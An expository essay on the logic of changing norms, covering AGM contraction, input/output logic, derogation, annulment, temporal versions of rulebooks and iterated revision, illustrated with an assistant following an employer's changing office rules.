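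### Same duties now, different duties later

Suppose one office has two rules: "if a client has a large account, reply that day" and "an account over €10,000 is large". A second office has the same two rules and a third, "if a client's account is over €10,000, reply that day". The third rule is redundant, so the two sets of rules have the same closure.

Both employers now raise the threshold for a large account to €20,000. In the first office, a client with €15,000 is no longer entitled to a same-day reply. In the second, the extra rule still requires one. The second employer may have wanted to protect existing clients, or may have forgotten that the old figure appeared twice.

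Maranhão and colleagues discuss a legal case of this form, in which the age of legal competence rises from 14 to 16 while another rule still mentions 14. They regard the reach of the new definition as a matter of interpretation. An assistant could create the same uncertainty by adding its own conclusions to the employer's list. The additions would change nothing at first, but some could remain after the rules they came from were cancelled.

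Defenders of closures can represent the difference between the offices by giving them different selection functions, one of which protects the redundant rule. But the selection function must then encode the information that the base recorded directly.

### Is the change really minimal?

In *Minimal belief change, Pareto-optimality and logical consequence*, Schulte (2002) describes the idea that belief changes should be minimal as widely held, and compares several principles for making that idea precise. AGM theory is often presented as an account of minimal change, but Hans Rott has doubted that it is one.

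Contraction theory itself gives grounds for doubting that the aim is to lose as little as possible. If it were, a contraction would always keep a whole remainder, meaning a maximal subset that does not imply the cancelled rule. This is maxichoice contraction, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls highly unrealistic. Partial meet contraction is designed to allow larger losses.

The postulates also permit very large losses. The Encyclopedia describes a revision that satisfies all six revision postulates but keeps only the new item and its consequences whenever that item contradicts K. Under this revision, moving the federal administration to Rio would repeal every other law in Brazil. Full meet contraction produces this result through the Levi identity, although it satisfies Recovery. Recovery guarantees that lost rules return if the cancelled rule is restored, but it doesn't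 limit how many are lost.

Rohit Parikh and others have proposed extra postulates that protect items irrelevant to a change. They divide K into parts that share no elementary letters, and allow a change to affect only the parts that share letters with the new item. This would protect a rule about the coffee machine when the employer cancels c → l. It wouldn't protect R1, because R1 shares the letter c with R3 and the cancelled rule. The employer would still need a suitable selection function to keep the duty to reply.

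## Do the postulates for changing beliefs hold for changing rules?

Treating the office rules as ordinary conditionals works poorly when the employer reverses a rule, because c → l and c → ¬l don't contradict each other. The pairs (c, l) and (c, ¬l) do require opposite things whenever a client writes, which is a good reason to keep them. But the AGM postulates were designed for sentences, and one of them causes problems when applied to pairs.

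Some legal theorists, including Hans Kelsen, hoped to avoid the problem by reasoning about statements such as "Norwegian law requires driving on the right", which are true or false. Audun Stolpe objects in *Norm-system revision* that this approach is either trivial or circular. If a code contains only the rules that somebody listed, such statements only describe what is on the list. If it also contains implied rules, we must know which rules imply which before we can tell whether a statement about the code is true, so we first need a logic of the rules themselves.

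### Four ways to derive duties

Makinson and van der Torre's four operations differ in which rules they count as implied.

- *Simple-minded output* is the three-step method of detachment described at the start. A rule also covers every more specific case: from (a, x) we can infer (b, x) if b entails a. We can combine duties that have the same condition, and infer whatever follows from a duty.
- *Basic output* adds reasoning by cases: from (a, x) and (b, x), infer (a ∨ b, x). It considers every way of settling what the facts leave open, and keeps the duties that arise in all of them.
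- *Reusable output* adds chaining instead: from (a, x) and (a ∧ x, y), infer (a, y).
- *Basic reusable output* allows both.

Two small tests distinguish them. In the first, a client writes and the assistant applies the four office rules. In the second, the assistant hasn't yet decided whether to reply and has only two rules: "if you reply to a client that day, enter the letter in the log" and "if you do not reply to a client that day, enter the letter in the log".

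| Operation | Must the assistant copy the lawyer? | Must the assistant make the log entry? |
|---|---|---|
| Simple-minded | no | no |
| Basic | no | yes |
| Reusable | yes | no |
| Basic reusable | yes | yes |

The choice of output operation affects what the employer can cancel. On Wednesday the employer said that the assistant needn't copy the lawyer just because a client has written. Under simple-minded or basic output, the code never contained that duty, so there is nothing to remove. R3 and R4 both stay, and the assistant will still copy the lawyer as soon as it opens the file. The employer's statement cancels a duty only under the two operations with chaining.

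Even the principle that a rule covers more specific cases is disputable, since more specific cases are often exceptions. Stolpe accepts the principle as a presumption, which later changes can override, while *Rational Monotony in I/O Logic* studies a variant of simple-minded output that replaces the principle with a more cautious one.

### Why recovery fails

Let N be a code that already contains every rule it implies under the chosen operation, out. N ÷ (a, x) is the code after somebody cancels (a, x). The six basic postulates for contraction become:

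| Postulate | Version for rules |
|---|---|
| Closure | N ÷ (a, x) = out(N ÷ (a, x)) |
| Success | If x is not a logical truth, (a, x) ∉ N ÷ (a, x) |
| Inclusion | N ÷ (a, x) ⊆ N |
| Vacuity | If (a, x) ∉ N, then N ÷ (a, x) = N |
| Extensionality | If (a, x) and (b, y) imply each other, N ÷ (a, x) = N ÷ (b, y) |
| Recovery | N ⊆ out((N ÷ (a, x)) ∪ {(a, x)}) |

*AGM Contraction and Revision of Rules* (Boella, Pigozzi and van der Torre, 2016) shows that these requirements are consistent for some input/output operations but not for others. Basic output can satisfy recovery together with the other requirements, but simple-minded output can't.

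For example, suppose the employer has issued only R1, (c, r), which requires a same-day reply whenever a client writes. R1 implies (c ∧ k, r), where k means that the message concerns a contract. This implied rule requires a same-day reply whenever a client writes about a contract. The employer cancels it and later restores it.

1. By success, the cancellation removes (c ∧ k, r).
2. R1 has to go too. It implies (c ∧ k, r), so by closure a code that kept R1 would still contain the cancelled rule.
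3. When the employer restores (c ∧ k, r), recovery requires R1 to return.
4. Under simple-minded output it can't. If all we know is that a client has written, the only rules that apply are those whose conditions follow from c. The condition c ∧ k doesn't, so the restored rule contributes nothing, and R1 is still missing.

Reusable output has the same problem. Chaining could trigger the restored rule only if another rule required every letter from a client to concern a contract. R1 implies no such rule, so by inclusion none can remain in the code.

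Basic output avoids this problem because the contracted code can keep (c ∧ ¬k, r), "if a client writes about something other than a contract, reply that day". When (c ∧ k, r) is added back, reasoning by cases combines the two into R1. The same method recovers any rule (b, y) lost in cancelling (a, x). The code can keep (b ∧ ¬a, y) and (b ∧ a, x → y) because neither helps to imply (a, x), and together with (a, x) they imply (b, y).

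Recovery for beliefs relies on a similar leftover. If we write R1 and the cancelled rule as sentences, contraction keeps the conditional (c ∧ k → r) → (c → r), which simplifies to c ∧ ¬k → r. Simple-minded output can also keep the corresponding rule, but it cannot combine that rule with the restored one.

In practice the loss is small. After the restoration, the assistant must reply if it knows that the letter concerns a contract or knows that it doesn't. Simple-minded output fails to produce the duty only when the assistant knows that a client has written but not whether the letter concerns a contract. This seems to be as much a weakness of simple-minded output as of contraction, because the assistant will owe a reply either way.

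Losing recovery also matters less for revision than for contraction. Maranhão and colleagues note that in the classical theory, the Levi identity still yields all the basic revision operations without requiring contraction to satisfy recovery. Boella and colleagues also use the identity to define revision for rules.

### Confining a change to one condition

Stolpe works with simple-minded output and agrees that recovery fails. He calls his contraction operation derogation and builds it as a partial meet contraction of the closed code. He then puts two postulates in the place of recovery:

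- *Input Dependence*: if cancelling (a, x) removes (b, y), then a entails b. Only rules with the same condition or a more general one can disappear.
- *Local Recovery*: if N contained (b, y), and a entails b, then adding (b, x) to the contracted code restores (b, y).

Suppose the employer's only rule is the merged one, "if a client writes, reply that day and open a file", and the employer cancels the duty to reply to clients about contracts. This requires removing the merged rule. Restoring the duty to reply about contracts doesn't bring the merged rule back, but adding the more general instruction "if a client writes, reply that day" does, because the code still contains "if a client writes, then open a file if you reply".

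An operation is a partial meet derogation if and only if it satisfies these two postulates together with closure, inclusion, success and extensionality. Vacuity follows from these six. This characterization doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because derogation satisfies a weaker postulate than recovery. Stolpe also proves that cancelling (a, x) corresponds to an ordinary AGM contraction of the obligations that arise in situation a. Recovery therefore still holds for rules whose condition is exactly a and fails only for more general rules.

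Amendment, Stolpe's counterpart of revision, removes (a, ¬x) before adding (a, x). It is meant to ensure consistency under the new rule's condition and leaves other conflicts in place. Stolpe defends this with the example of someone who volunteers for both the fire brigade and the Red Cross. A fire and an avalanche could happen at the same time in different places, and the volunteer couldn't attend both. Volunteering for both was still reasonable, and a good model should show the conflict without removing either commitment.

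Suppose R1 is in force and the employer issues R2, "if a message concerns a contract, do not reply that day". Amendment first removes any rule requiring a reply to every message about a contract. R1 doesn't imply such a rule, since people who aren't clients can also write about contracts. So amendment only adds R2, and R1 and R2 will clash when a client writes about a contract. If the employer instead says "if a client writes about a contract, do not reply that day", amendment removes R1 but keeps the duty to reply to clients about other matters.

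Derogation and amendment can each be defined in terms of the other. To cancel (a, x), we can amend the code with (a, ¬x) and keep only the rules that the old code also contained. This is the Harper identity, which reverses the Levi identity.

Extensionality needs more care for amendment. "If a client writes, reply or do not reply" and "if it is Sunday, reply or do not reply" are logically equivalent because neither requires anything. Yet amending with the first removes contradictory duties from the case where a client writes, while amending with the second removes them from Sundays. Stolpe therefore requires extensionality only for rules with equivalent conditions. He criticizes an earlier version of Boella and colleagues' work for proposing the unrestricted postulate, and thinks they might have noticed the problem if they had built an operation to test the postulate on.

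Input Dependence has a more awkward consequence. When the employer cancels "if a client writes about a contract, reply that day", the code must keep "if a client writes about a contract and it is raining, reply that day", because its condition is more specific. The version for dry days must stay for the same reason, so an assistant that records the weather would still have to reply to every such letter. If the employer had instead amended the code with "if a client writes about a contract, do not reply that day", the assistant would face contradictory rules whether or not it was raining.

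The problem comes from combining a closed code with an operation that can't reason by cases. Under basic output, the wet and dry versions together imply the cancelled rule, so derogation must remove at least one of them, and a suitable selection function removes both. The problem is also less serious if we apply derogation afresh to each fully described situation. Stolpe's account of permission works somewhat like this. Norwegian law, for example, bans processing personal information except in listed cases, such as when the person consents. On his account, the set of applicable rules shrinks whenever one of those cases arises.

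### Adding an exception

Changing the base avoids the weather problem because the base contains only R1, so removing R1 leaves no special versions behind. Boella and colleagues show that two of Sven Ove Hansson's representation results for belief bases also hold for rule bases, and conclude that results about bases generally transfer to rules much better than results about closures do. But Maranhão and colleagues point out that base contraction can remove too much. In this example, it would end the duty to answer a client who asks about parking.

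Juliano Maranhão's refinement operator replaces the rule with a narrower one. R1 becomes (c ∧ ¬k, r), "if a client writes about something other than a contract, reply that day". This also removes the wet-weather and dry-weather versions of the cancelled duty, which Input Dependence would have kept. That counts against Input Dependence as a general requirement, because an employer who makes an exception for contracts surely means it to hold whatever the weather.

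Refinement can also narrow a new rule before it is added to the code. If R2 arrives after R1, the assistant could keep R1 unchanged and read R2 as covering only messages from people who aren't clients. Narrowing either rule removes the clash, but the two refinements give opposite answers when a client writes about a contract, so the assistant still has to find out which one the employer wants.

Maranhão and colleagues use a dispute about searching mobile phones as an example. Suppose that police may examine property with a search order but need an interception order to read communications. Stored messages seem to be both property and communication. Brazil's Superior Court of Justice treated them as communication in 2014 and as stored data in 2016, and Germany's Constitutional Court also treated information stored on a phone as data. In *Riley v. California* (2014), a case about searches during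 arrests, the US Supreme Court made an exception for the digital content of phones. Maranhão and colleagues think that refining the search rule disturbs the law less than changing the definitions of data, property and communication, because other rules depend on those definitions.

The assistant must record more facts for a refined rule to apply. R1 applied to a letter about parking as soon as the assistant noted that a client had written. The refined rule applies only if the assistant also notes that the letter doesn't concern a contract, because input/output logic doesn't treat the absence of k from the facts as ¬k.

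### Treating rules as formulas

Wheeler and Alberti (2011), in *NO Revision and NO Contraction*, instead treat norms as propositional formulas. Their logic, NO, has two modal operators and covers both norms and obligations. They construct revision and contraction operators that satisfy all the corresponding AGM postulates. When norms are formulas, one rule can appear inside a conditional about another, and classical contraction relies on such conditionals to satisfy the recovery postulate.

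However, restoring recovery has a drawback. Recovery is the reason the assistant sent copies by both email and courier after the employer had cancelled the courier rule and asked only for email. Wheeler and Alberti also need to answer the old objection that rules are neither true nor false, and they offer independent reasons for treating norms as formulas.

A dynamic logic can also express the changes themselves in its formulas, for example that once a certain rule is removed, the assistant may leave a letter unanswered. It can express changes to permissions and classification rules in the same way.

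Whichever language we choose, changing a rule is different from changing an obligation. A rule connects possible facts with obligations, so changing it affects situations that haven't arisen yet and may leave every present obligation as it was. Maranhão and colleagues describe a 2009 Brazilian statute that made explicit a prohibition that two existing rules already implied, after a controversial Supreme Court decision had contradicted that prohibition.

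The difference matters when an employer mentions only the obligation. Suppose a client asks about parking and the employer says, "Don't bother replying to this one." The assistant knows it has no duty to answer this letter, but the employer may have cancelled R1, made an exception for questions about parking, or excused the assistant once without changing any rule. All three have the same effect on this letter, but they differ in what the assistant should do when the next client writes.

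## Does a cancelled rule lose its past effects as well?

Suppose R2 takes effect on Monday and ranks above R1. On Tuesday a client writes about a contract, and the assistant holds back the reply, as R2 requires. On Wednesday the employer cancels R2. From then on, the assistant must answer such letters on the day they arrive. If the cancellation also applies to Tuesday, the assistant should have answered Tuesday's letter that day too. An employer who only says "R2 no longer applies" hasn't settled whether it does.

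### When a rule exists and when it has effects

Maranhão and colleagues separate a rule's validity (its membership in the system) from its efficacy (its ability to produce effects during a certain period). The period in which a rule is valid need not match the period in which it has effects. A repealed rule may still govern events that happened before the repeal, so it is invalid but applicable. If a statute suspends some labour laws during a pandemic, those laws are valid but inapplicable while suspended.

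*Time, Defeasible Logic and Belief Revision* (Tamargo, Martinez and colleagues, 2021) goes further and distinguishes four times: when a rule joins the system, when it comes into force, when it becomes applicable, and when its effects hold. All four differ in Italy's budget law for 2018. Parliament enacted it on 23 December 2017, and it came into force on 1 January 2018. One paragraph became applicable only in January 2019, while certain tax effects covered cases from December 2017.

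*Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) applies a related distinction from database research to legal texts. Valid time is when a rule has legal effect, and transaction time is when the official system recorded it. "Valid time" therefore corresponds to efficacy, not to what Maranhão and colleagues call validity.

### Three ways to switch off R2

Abrogation ends a rule's effects from now on, which lawyers call *ex nunc*. Annulment also cancels its past effects, or *ex tunc*. Suspension switches a rule off for a period while it stays valid. If R1 is in force throughout, the three have these results for clients' letters about contracts:

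| On Wednesday the employer | Was a reply due on Tuesday? | Is a same-day reply due on Thursday? | And a month later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| abrogates R2 | no | yes | yes |
| annuls R2 | yes | yes | yes |
| suspends R2 for a week | no | yes | no |

After an annulment, the assistant turns out to have broken R1 on Tuesday by following the instructions it had. The employer can't reasonably blame it for that, but may still want the consequences of the breach to apply. If another rule requires an apology for every late reply, the client is owed one after an annulment but not after an abrogation.

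Annulment makes the most sense when something was wrong with the rule from the start. Maranhão and colleagues mention courts that annul a rule because its author lacked authority, followed the wrong procedure or contradicted a higher rule. In the office example, a colleague might have issued R2 without the employer's permission.

Authors use the terms for cancelling a rule differently. The legal philosopher Hans Kelsen rejected the traditional contrast between abrogation as total repeal and derogation as partial repeal. Maranhão and colleagues reserve "abrogation" for whole statutes and call the removal of particular rules "derogation". Their "annulment" cancels a rule's effects either from the rule's beginning or only from the court's declaration, depending on how serious the defect is. An instruction to "annul" a rule therefore needs to state the date from which its effects are cancelled.

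### Defeasible logic

In *Changing Legal Systems*, two linked papers from 2008 that led to a 2010 journal article, Governatori and Rotolo look for a logic that can derive the different results of abrogation and annulment. They use defeasible logic, which Donald Nute developed in the 1980s. A theory in this logic consists of facts, rules and a superiority relation that ranks some rules above others. Like ASPIC+, the logic has strict rules, written A → B, and defeasible rules, written A ⇒ B. It also has defeaters, written A ⇝ B, which cannot establish B but can stop other rules from establishing its opposite.

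R1 and R2 are defeasible rules. The rule "If the message is an automatic notice, a reply may be unnecessary" would be a defeater, because it can block the duty to reply without forbidding a reply. A defeater opposes a conclusion, whereas an undercutter in formal argumentation attacks a particular rule.

To prove B defeasibly, provided that strict rules and facts don't already prove ¬B:

1. Find a strict or defeasible rule for B whose conditions you have proved.
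2. List every rule for ¬B, including defeaters.
3. Show that each of these either doesn't apply or ranks below some applicable strict or defeasible rule for B.

The logic is skeptical, so if R1 and R2 are unranked, the assistant can't prove a duty to send Tuesday's reply or a duty not to. If R2 ranks above R1, it can prove that it must not reply. The logic always produces a single set of conclusions, and the time to compute them grows in proportion to the size of the theory.

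### Why deleting the rule isn't enough

Suppose the employer has three more rules:

- L1: if a reply has to wait, put the letter on the lawyer's list.
- L2: if a letter is on the lawyer's list, book an hour with the lawyer.
- L3: if a letter comes from a large account, book an hour with the lawyer.

Tuesday's client has a large account. The reply has to wait under R2, so the letter goes on the list under L1, and L2 and L3 both require the assistant to book the hour.

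Governatori and Rotolo first try to model removal without using time. Their attempts fail in instructive ways, which the office rules can illustrate:

- Delete only R2's conclusion, that the reply has to wait. The letter stays on the lawyer's list although the only reason for listing it has gone. This contraction satisfies all the AGM postulates, so the postulates don't guarantee a sensible annulment.
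- Delete that conclusion and everything derivable from it. The hour with the lawyer now disappears too, although L3 requires it independently.
- Add a defeater that outranks R2 but ranks below any other rule for the same conclusion. This blocks the right effects for an annulment, but R2 remains in the rulebook.
- Delete R2 itself and work out the conclusions again. This gives the right result for an annulment but not for an abrogation, which may leave Tuesday's list entry in place.

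The last failure affects any assistant that keeps an undated list of rules. If it deletes R2 and later uses the list to check what it should have done on Tuesday, it will treat every cancellation as an annulment, whatever the employer intended.

Cancelling a rule should sometimes remove only some of its past effects. In Governatori and Rotolo's example, a 2006 rule classes people with an income below €5,000 as needy, and another lets needy people live in a council house for free. In 2007 the limit falls to €3,000, and a new rule gives needy people medical aid. If the legislature retroactively abrogates the old definition, lawyers may argue that somebody with an income of €4,000 keeps the house, an indirect effect of that definition, but no longer counts as needy and so gets no medical aid.

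Governatori and Rotolo conclude that belief or base revision captures these changes only partly, and that retroactive changes are hard or impossible to model without representing time. Rotolo (2010) later adjusts this conclusion in *Retroactive Legal Changes and Revision Theory*, arguing that base revision can capture significant aspects of annulment, abrogation and derogation under some restrictions.

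### Successive versions of the rulebook

Governatori and Rotolo's solution is to represent a legal system as a series of versions, each with its own timeline. A rule has one time stamp for when it is in force and another for the version that contains it. On Monday the employer adds:

(R2: k ⇒ ¬r)^Monday @ Monday

The first "Monday" is when R2 comes into force, and the one after @ labels the version. If both stamps are persistent, R2 stays in force on later days and carries over into later versions unless something changes it. The premise and conclusion have dates too, so strictly speaking, a standing rule like R2 needs a copy for each day.

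A question also needs two times, as in "What was due on Tuesday, according to Wednesday's version?" To answer it, Governatori and Rotolo first collect the rules in Wednesday's version, including any that carry over from earlier versions. They then select the rules that were in force on Tuesday and apply defeasible logic to them.

A retroactive change does not alter the old version of the rules. If the employer annuls R2, Tuesday's version still forbids a reply on Tuesday, while Wednesday's version requires a reply on Tuesday. Tuesday's version is the one to consult when checking whether the assistant followed its instructions, and Wednesday's is the one to consult when deciding whether to apologize to the client.

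The date of a decision can matter even without backdating. In another of their examples, a tax rule in force from 1 January sets a top rate of 50% for people with incomes over $100,000. An amendment in force from 15 February lowers the rate to 30%. An employee who passes the threshold on 4 January is taxed at 50% if she files her return on 20 January, but at 30% if she files after 15 February.

The ranking can also change with time. Water restrictions in South East Queensland in 2007 generally banned watering gardens, but allowed it at odd-numbered houses on Tuesdays, Thursdays and Saturdays. Governatori and Rotolo represent this by ranking the permission above the ban on those days and below it on other days.

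The employer changes the rulebook through meta-rules, whose conclusions are themselves rules. An abrogation makes R2 a void rule from Wednesday, so R2 still exists but no longer produces anything. An annulment makes R2 an empty rule from Monday, so the new version of the rulebook contains no R2 for those days.

This distinction matters when the employer backdates a change to a time when the rule had already produced conclusions. A defeasible conclusion can carry over from an old version only if the rule behind it still exists in the new one. A void rule still exists, so its earlier conclusions can carry over, but those of an empty rule can't because the rule no longer exists.

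### Conclusions drawn from the withdrawn rule

Annulling R2 doesn't automatically take the letter off the lawyer's list. The entry came from L1, which is still in the rulebook, and the assistant applied L1 correctly on Tuesday. If conclusions carry over between versions of the rulebook, the entry stays on the list, even though it depended on a conclusion that the employer has annulled.

Governatori and Rotolo therefore mark conclusions as annulled and pass the mark along:

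1. Mark R2's conclusion.
2. For each rule that used a marked conclusion, add a copy that marks its own conclusion too. The list entry becomes marked through L1, and the mark could reach the booking through L2.
3. Add defeaters that stop marked conclusions from carrying over.
4. If an unaffected rule supports the same conclusion, add a stronger rule that rejects the mark. L3 protects the booking in this way.

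The annulment removes the list entry but not the hour with the lawyer, while an abrogation would remove neither. This follows the pattern of an example by Governatori and Rotolo, which has four rules. In their example, abrogating the first rule takes one new entry in the rulebook, while annulling it takes eight.

The procedure can cancel the conclusion that the assistant had to book the hour, but it can't cancel the booking. If L3 had not applied and the lawyer had already sent a bill, the employer would have to decide whether to pay it.

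### Giving each rule an interval

A simpler approach keeps belief revision but adds dates. Tamargo, Martinez and colleagues (2019), in *An Axiomatic Characterization of Temporalised Belief Revision in the Law*, write a rule that gives people unemployed from 1980 to 1983 a tax exemption from 1984 to 1986 as:

Unemployed^[1980,1983] → Tax exemption^[1984,1986]

The exemption follows only if the person was unemployed throughout the first interval. Opposite conclusions contradict each other only if their intervals overlap, so an exemption in 1984 is compatible with no exemption in 1985.

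When a new rule contradicts an old one, the new rule prevails, and the revision operator removes the old rule or shortens its interval. If a rule is effective from 2001 to 2008 and the legislature adds a contrary rule in 2006, the old rule remains effective from 2001 to 2005. If a rule grants an exemption from 1984 to 1986 and a new government revokes it for 1985 and 1986, a rule granting it only for 1984 replaces the original.

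We can use intervals to describe all three ways of switching off R2. An abrogation on Wednesday shortens its interval to Monday and Tuesday, and an annulment removes the interval entirely. A suspension leaves a gap between two intervals, which the framework can represent because the same sentence may appear with several intervals.

Tamargo and colleagues prove a representation theorem that links their construction to a set of postulates, as the AGM theorems do for ordinary revision. But their 2019 model dates only when a rule is effective and when its effects hold, not the versions of the rule base. After an annulment, the revised base doesn't show that R2 was in force on Tuesday under that day's instructions, so the assistant would need to keep an old copy to defend itself. *An approach to temporalised legal revision through addition of literals* (2024) presents a revision model for legal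 systems in which a rule may join the system, come into force and produce effects at different times, sometimes retroactively.

### What kind of act is a cancellation?

Kelsen wrote in 1960 that a conflict of norms was as meaningless as a logical contradiction. Two years later, in his article "Derogation", he accepted that two conflicting norms could both be valid until somebody repealed one or both. He also described repeal as a special function of norms. A repealing norm only ends another norm's validity, and doesn't order, forbid or authorize any behaviour.

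In *Kelsen on Derogation and Normative Conflicts*, Carpentier (2020) accepts this account of repeal but criticizes Kelsen for treating repeal as the only way to solve a conflict. Judges often apply one of two conflicting norms without affecting the validity of the other. Carpentier seems right, since R1 still covers questions about parking after R2 has prevailed over it on Tuesday.

In *Sobre el concepto de orden jurídico*, Alchourrón and Bulygin treat promulgation and derogation as different kinds of act. Adding a rule always has a single result, but removing an implied rule may not. They describe a legal order as a sequence of systems, in which each act that creates or repeals a rule starts a new system. The sequence resembles Governatori and Rotolo's series of versions, but has no second timeline inside each version.

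Schmill Ordóñez, in *La derogación y la anulación como modalidades del ámbito temporal de validez*, thinks that repeal requires no special function or act. Legislators usually give a law a starting date but no end date, because they can't foresee when they will want to replace it. A repeal fills in the missing date and mentions the old law only to identify it. He points out that constitutions generally require the same procedure for repealing a law as for making one, as we would expect if the repeal completes the original law.

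These views could lead to different results if the employer says on Friday, "Forget what I said on Wednesday." Maranhão and colleagues hold that a rule that only repeals another has no further effect once it has done so. On that view, withdrawing the repeal doesn't revive R2, and the employer has to issue R2 again. If Wednesday's instruction only gave R2 an end date, deleting the date would naturally let R2 continue. In the model with versions, the employer can add a stronger meta-rule that restores R2 from Wednesday. Under Friday's version, an assistant that answered a contract letter on Thursday would then have broken R2.

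## What happens over a long series of changing instructions?

The employer tells the assistant to reply to a client, then to open a file for that client, and then says, "There isn't time for both, so do one at most." The assistant must drop at least one task, but the employer hasn't said which.

AGM theory gives little help. The first two instructions are compatible, so the assistant accepts both. The third contradicts the two taken together, and the postulates then allow any consistent result that rules out doing both. The assistant could settle on only replying, only opening a file, or doing neither. It could also leave open any two of these options or all three, which makes seven permitted results.

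### The part that AGM leaves free

Booth and Meyer (2011), in *Admissible and Restrained Revision*, explain the gap using an ordering of possible worlds from most to least plausible. Someone who learns α comes to believe whatever holds in all of the most plausible worlds where α is true. For commands, we can read "plausible" as "acceptable", which gives an ordering like the one Lewis considered for permissions. AGM fixes which worlds rank highest after a change but not the order of the rest, and that order determines the response to the next instruction.

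Darwiche and Pearl (1997), in *On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision*, argue that AGM is too weak to preserve conditional beliefs, which are about what you would believe if you learned something else. The assistant has similar conditional plans, such as opening a file if the employer rules out a reply. Darwiche and Pearl add four postulates. Let E be the assistant's whole state, including the ordering, and B(E) the instructions it currently accepts and their consequences. E \* α \* β is the state after it receives α and then β.

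| Postulate | In symbols | Effect of α on the ordering |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | If β ⊨ α, then B(E \* α \* β) = B(E \* β) | Worlds where α is true keep their order among themselves. |
| C2 | If β ⊨ ¬α, then B(E \* α \* β) = B(E \* β) | Worlds where α is false keep their order among themselves. |
| C3 | If α ∈ B(E \* β), then α ∈ B(E \* α \* β) | An α-world that ranked above a ¬α-world stays above it. |
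| C4 | If ¬α ∉ B(E \* β), then ¬α ∉ B(E \* α \* β) | An α-world that ranked at least as high as a ¬α-world still does. |

C1 makes an instruction redundant when a more specific one follows it. If the employer says "copy somebody" and then "copy the lawyer", the first instruction makes no difference. C2 makes an instruction redundant when a later one contradicts it. For C3, suppose an order to open a file would by itself lead the assistant to copy the lawyer. The assistant must then still copy the lawyer if it was explicitly told to do so before being told to open the file. C4 prevents an instruction from causing its own rejection. Given the AGM postulates, each condition in the middle column holds exactly when the one on the right does.

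These postulates reduce the seven results to three. The assistant can only reply, only open a file, or leave open which of the two to do. Doing neither is no longer acceptable, because replying without opening a file ranks above doing neither after the instruction "reply", and C2 preserves that order when "open a file" arrives.

### Three ways to revise the ordering

Write the ordering as a list of classes [C₀, C₁, ..., Cₘ], best first, where worlds in the same class are equally good. Let min(A) be the best worlds in which the new instruction A is obeyed. Liberatore (2025), in *Forgetting in short and heterogeneous sequences of belief revisions*, gives formulas for many methods, including these three:

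- *Natural revision* moves min(A) to the top and changes nothing else: [min(A), C₀ \ min(A), ..., Cₘ \ min(A)].
- *Lexicographic revision* puts every world that obeys A above every world that doesn't, and otherwise keeps the old order: [C₀ ∩ A, ..., Cₘ ∩ A, C₀ \ A, ..., Cₘ \ A].
- *Restrained revision* moves min(A) to the top, then splits each remaining class so that A only breaks ties: [min(A), (C₀ ∩ A) \ min(A), C₀ \ A, ..., (Cₘ ∩ A) \ min(A), Cₘ \ A].

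Here the backslash means "without", and empty classes disappear. Suppose all four worlds start out equal. The table shows the ordering after each instruction, with ">" for "better than" and commas between equals.

| Instruction | Natural | Lexicographic | Restrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Reply" | both, reply only > file only, neither | both, reply only > file only, neither | both, reply only > file only, neither |
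| "Open a file" | both > reply only > file only, neither | both > file only > reply only > neither | both > reply only > file only > neither |
| "Not both" | reply only > both > file only, neither | file only > reply only > neither > both | reply only > both > file only > neither |

After the third instruction, the assistant replies without opening a file under natural and restrained revision, but opens a file without replying under lexicographic revision.

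The difference arises at the second step. Under lexicographic revision, "open a file" raises every world in which the assistant opens a file, including the one in which it doesn't reply. The other two methods raise only the best of these worlds, in which the assistant both replies and opens a file, so the remaining worlds are still ranked by whether it replies.

Lexicographic revision applies the principle that later rules prevail to the whole series. Brewka's method for ranked commands, with the newest ranked highest, gives the same answer without drawing up an ordering. The assistant accepts "not both" first, then "open a file", and drops "reply" because it conflicts with those two. *On Mixed Iterated Revisions* (2021) proves a theorem that links lexicographic revision to maximal consistent sets in this way.

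Under natural and restrained revision, the newest instruction prevails over the other two, but the oldest prevails over the middle one. This looks odd by comparison, and Hans Rott calls this kind of mismatch between recency and importance "temporal incoherence".

### Does newer always mean stronger?

Booth and Meyer give an example in which favouring the newest item leads to the wrong result. You see a red creature in a wildlife park, too far away to identify. A local says that if it is red, it is a bird. The creature then comes closer and is clearly not a bird. Lexicographic revision makes you stop believing that the creature is red, because the local's remark is newer than your observation. Restrained revision keeps the observation and rejects the remark, which seems right.

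The corresponding series of commands is "reply", "if you reply, open a file" and "don't open a file". Lexicographic revision cancels the reply so that the assistant still complies with the conditional instruction. Restrained revision keeps the reply and drops the conditional instruction. Most employers would probably expect the assistant to reply, since they mentioned the file only as something to accompany the reply.

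Darwiche and Pearl have an example that favours the newer item. You believe that exactly one of John and Mary committed a murder. You then get persuasive evidence against John, and later against Mary. They think you should conclude that both did it, which is the result of lexicographic revision. Under restrained revision, you keep the original belief in a single murderer and conclude that John is innocent.

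With commands, neither answer is clearly better. Suppose the employer says "send a copy to exactly one of the lawyer and the accountant", then "send it to the accountant", then "send it to the lawyer". The employer may have changed the recipient, as in restrained revision, or may now want two copies sent, as in lexicographic revision. The ordering doesn't indicate which the employer meant, so choosing a method is partly a guess about how the employer talks.

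*On Definite Iterated Belief Revision with Belief Algebras* (2025) aims to remove the choice of operator by using postulates strong enough to determine a single one. It also gives an algorithm for computing the result, but the algorithm takes time exponential in the number of worlds, and that number doubles with each additional yes-or-no question. A single operator also isn't much use to an assistant if what the employer means varies from one conversation to the next.

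### Objections to the second postulate

C2 has attracted the most criticism. Daniel Lehmann pointed out in 1995 that Darwiche and Pearl's original 1994 postulates were inconsistent with AGM. Two offices can illustrate the problem, one with the instruction "reply or open a file" and the other with "reply or leave the file closed".

1. Both employers say "reply". Each original instruction follows from this, so both assistants now accept exactly the same things.
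2. Both employers then say "do not reply". By C2, the result must be the same as if neither had said "reply".
3. The assistant in one office must therefore open a file, and the assistant in the other must leave it closed.

The two assistants accept the same things after step 1 but rank the worlds without a reply differently. If revision depended only on what they accepted, they would have to respond in the same way at step 3. In their 1997 version, Darwiche and Pearl therefore apply revision to whole states.

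This repair makes C2 consistent but not necessarily reasonable. Suppose all worlds are equal at first, and the employer says "reply and open a file", then "do not reply". The later instruction contradicts the earlier one, so C2 requires the assistant to act as if it had never received the earlier one. The assistant then has no duty to open a file, although the employer objected only to the reply.

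That outcome also conflicts with Rohit Parikh's proposal that a change should affect only relevant items. "Do not reply" has nothing to do with files, so on his view the file should stay. Aravanis's *Observations on Darwiche and Pearl's Approach for Iterated Belief Revision* (2019) shows that the conflict between the Darwiche–Pearl postulates and relevance rules out a whole class of intuitive operators.

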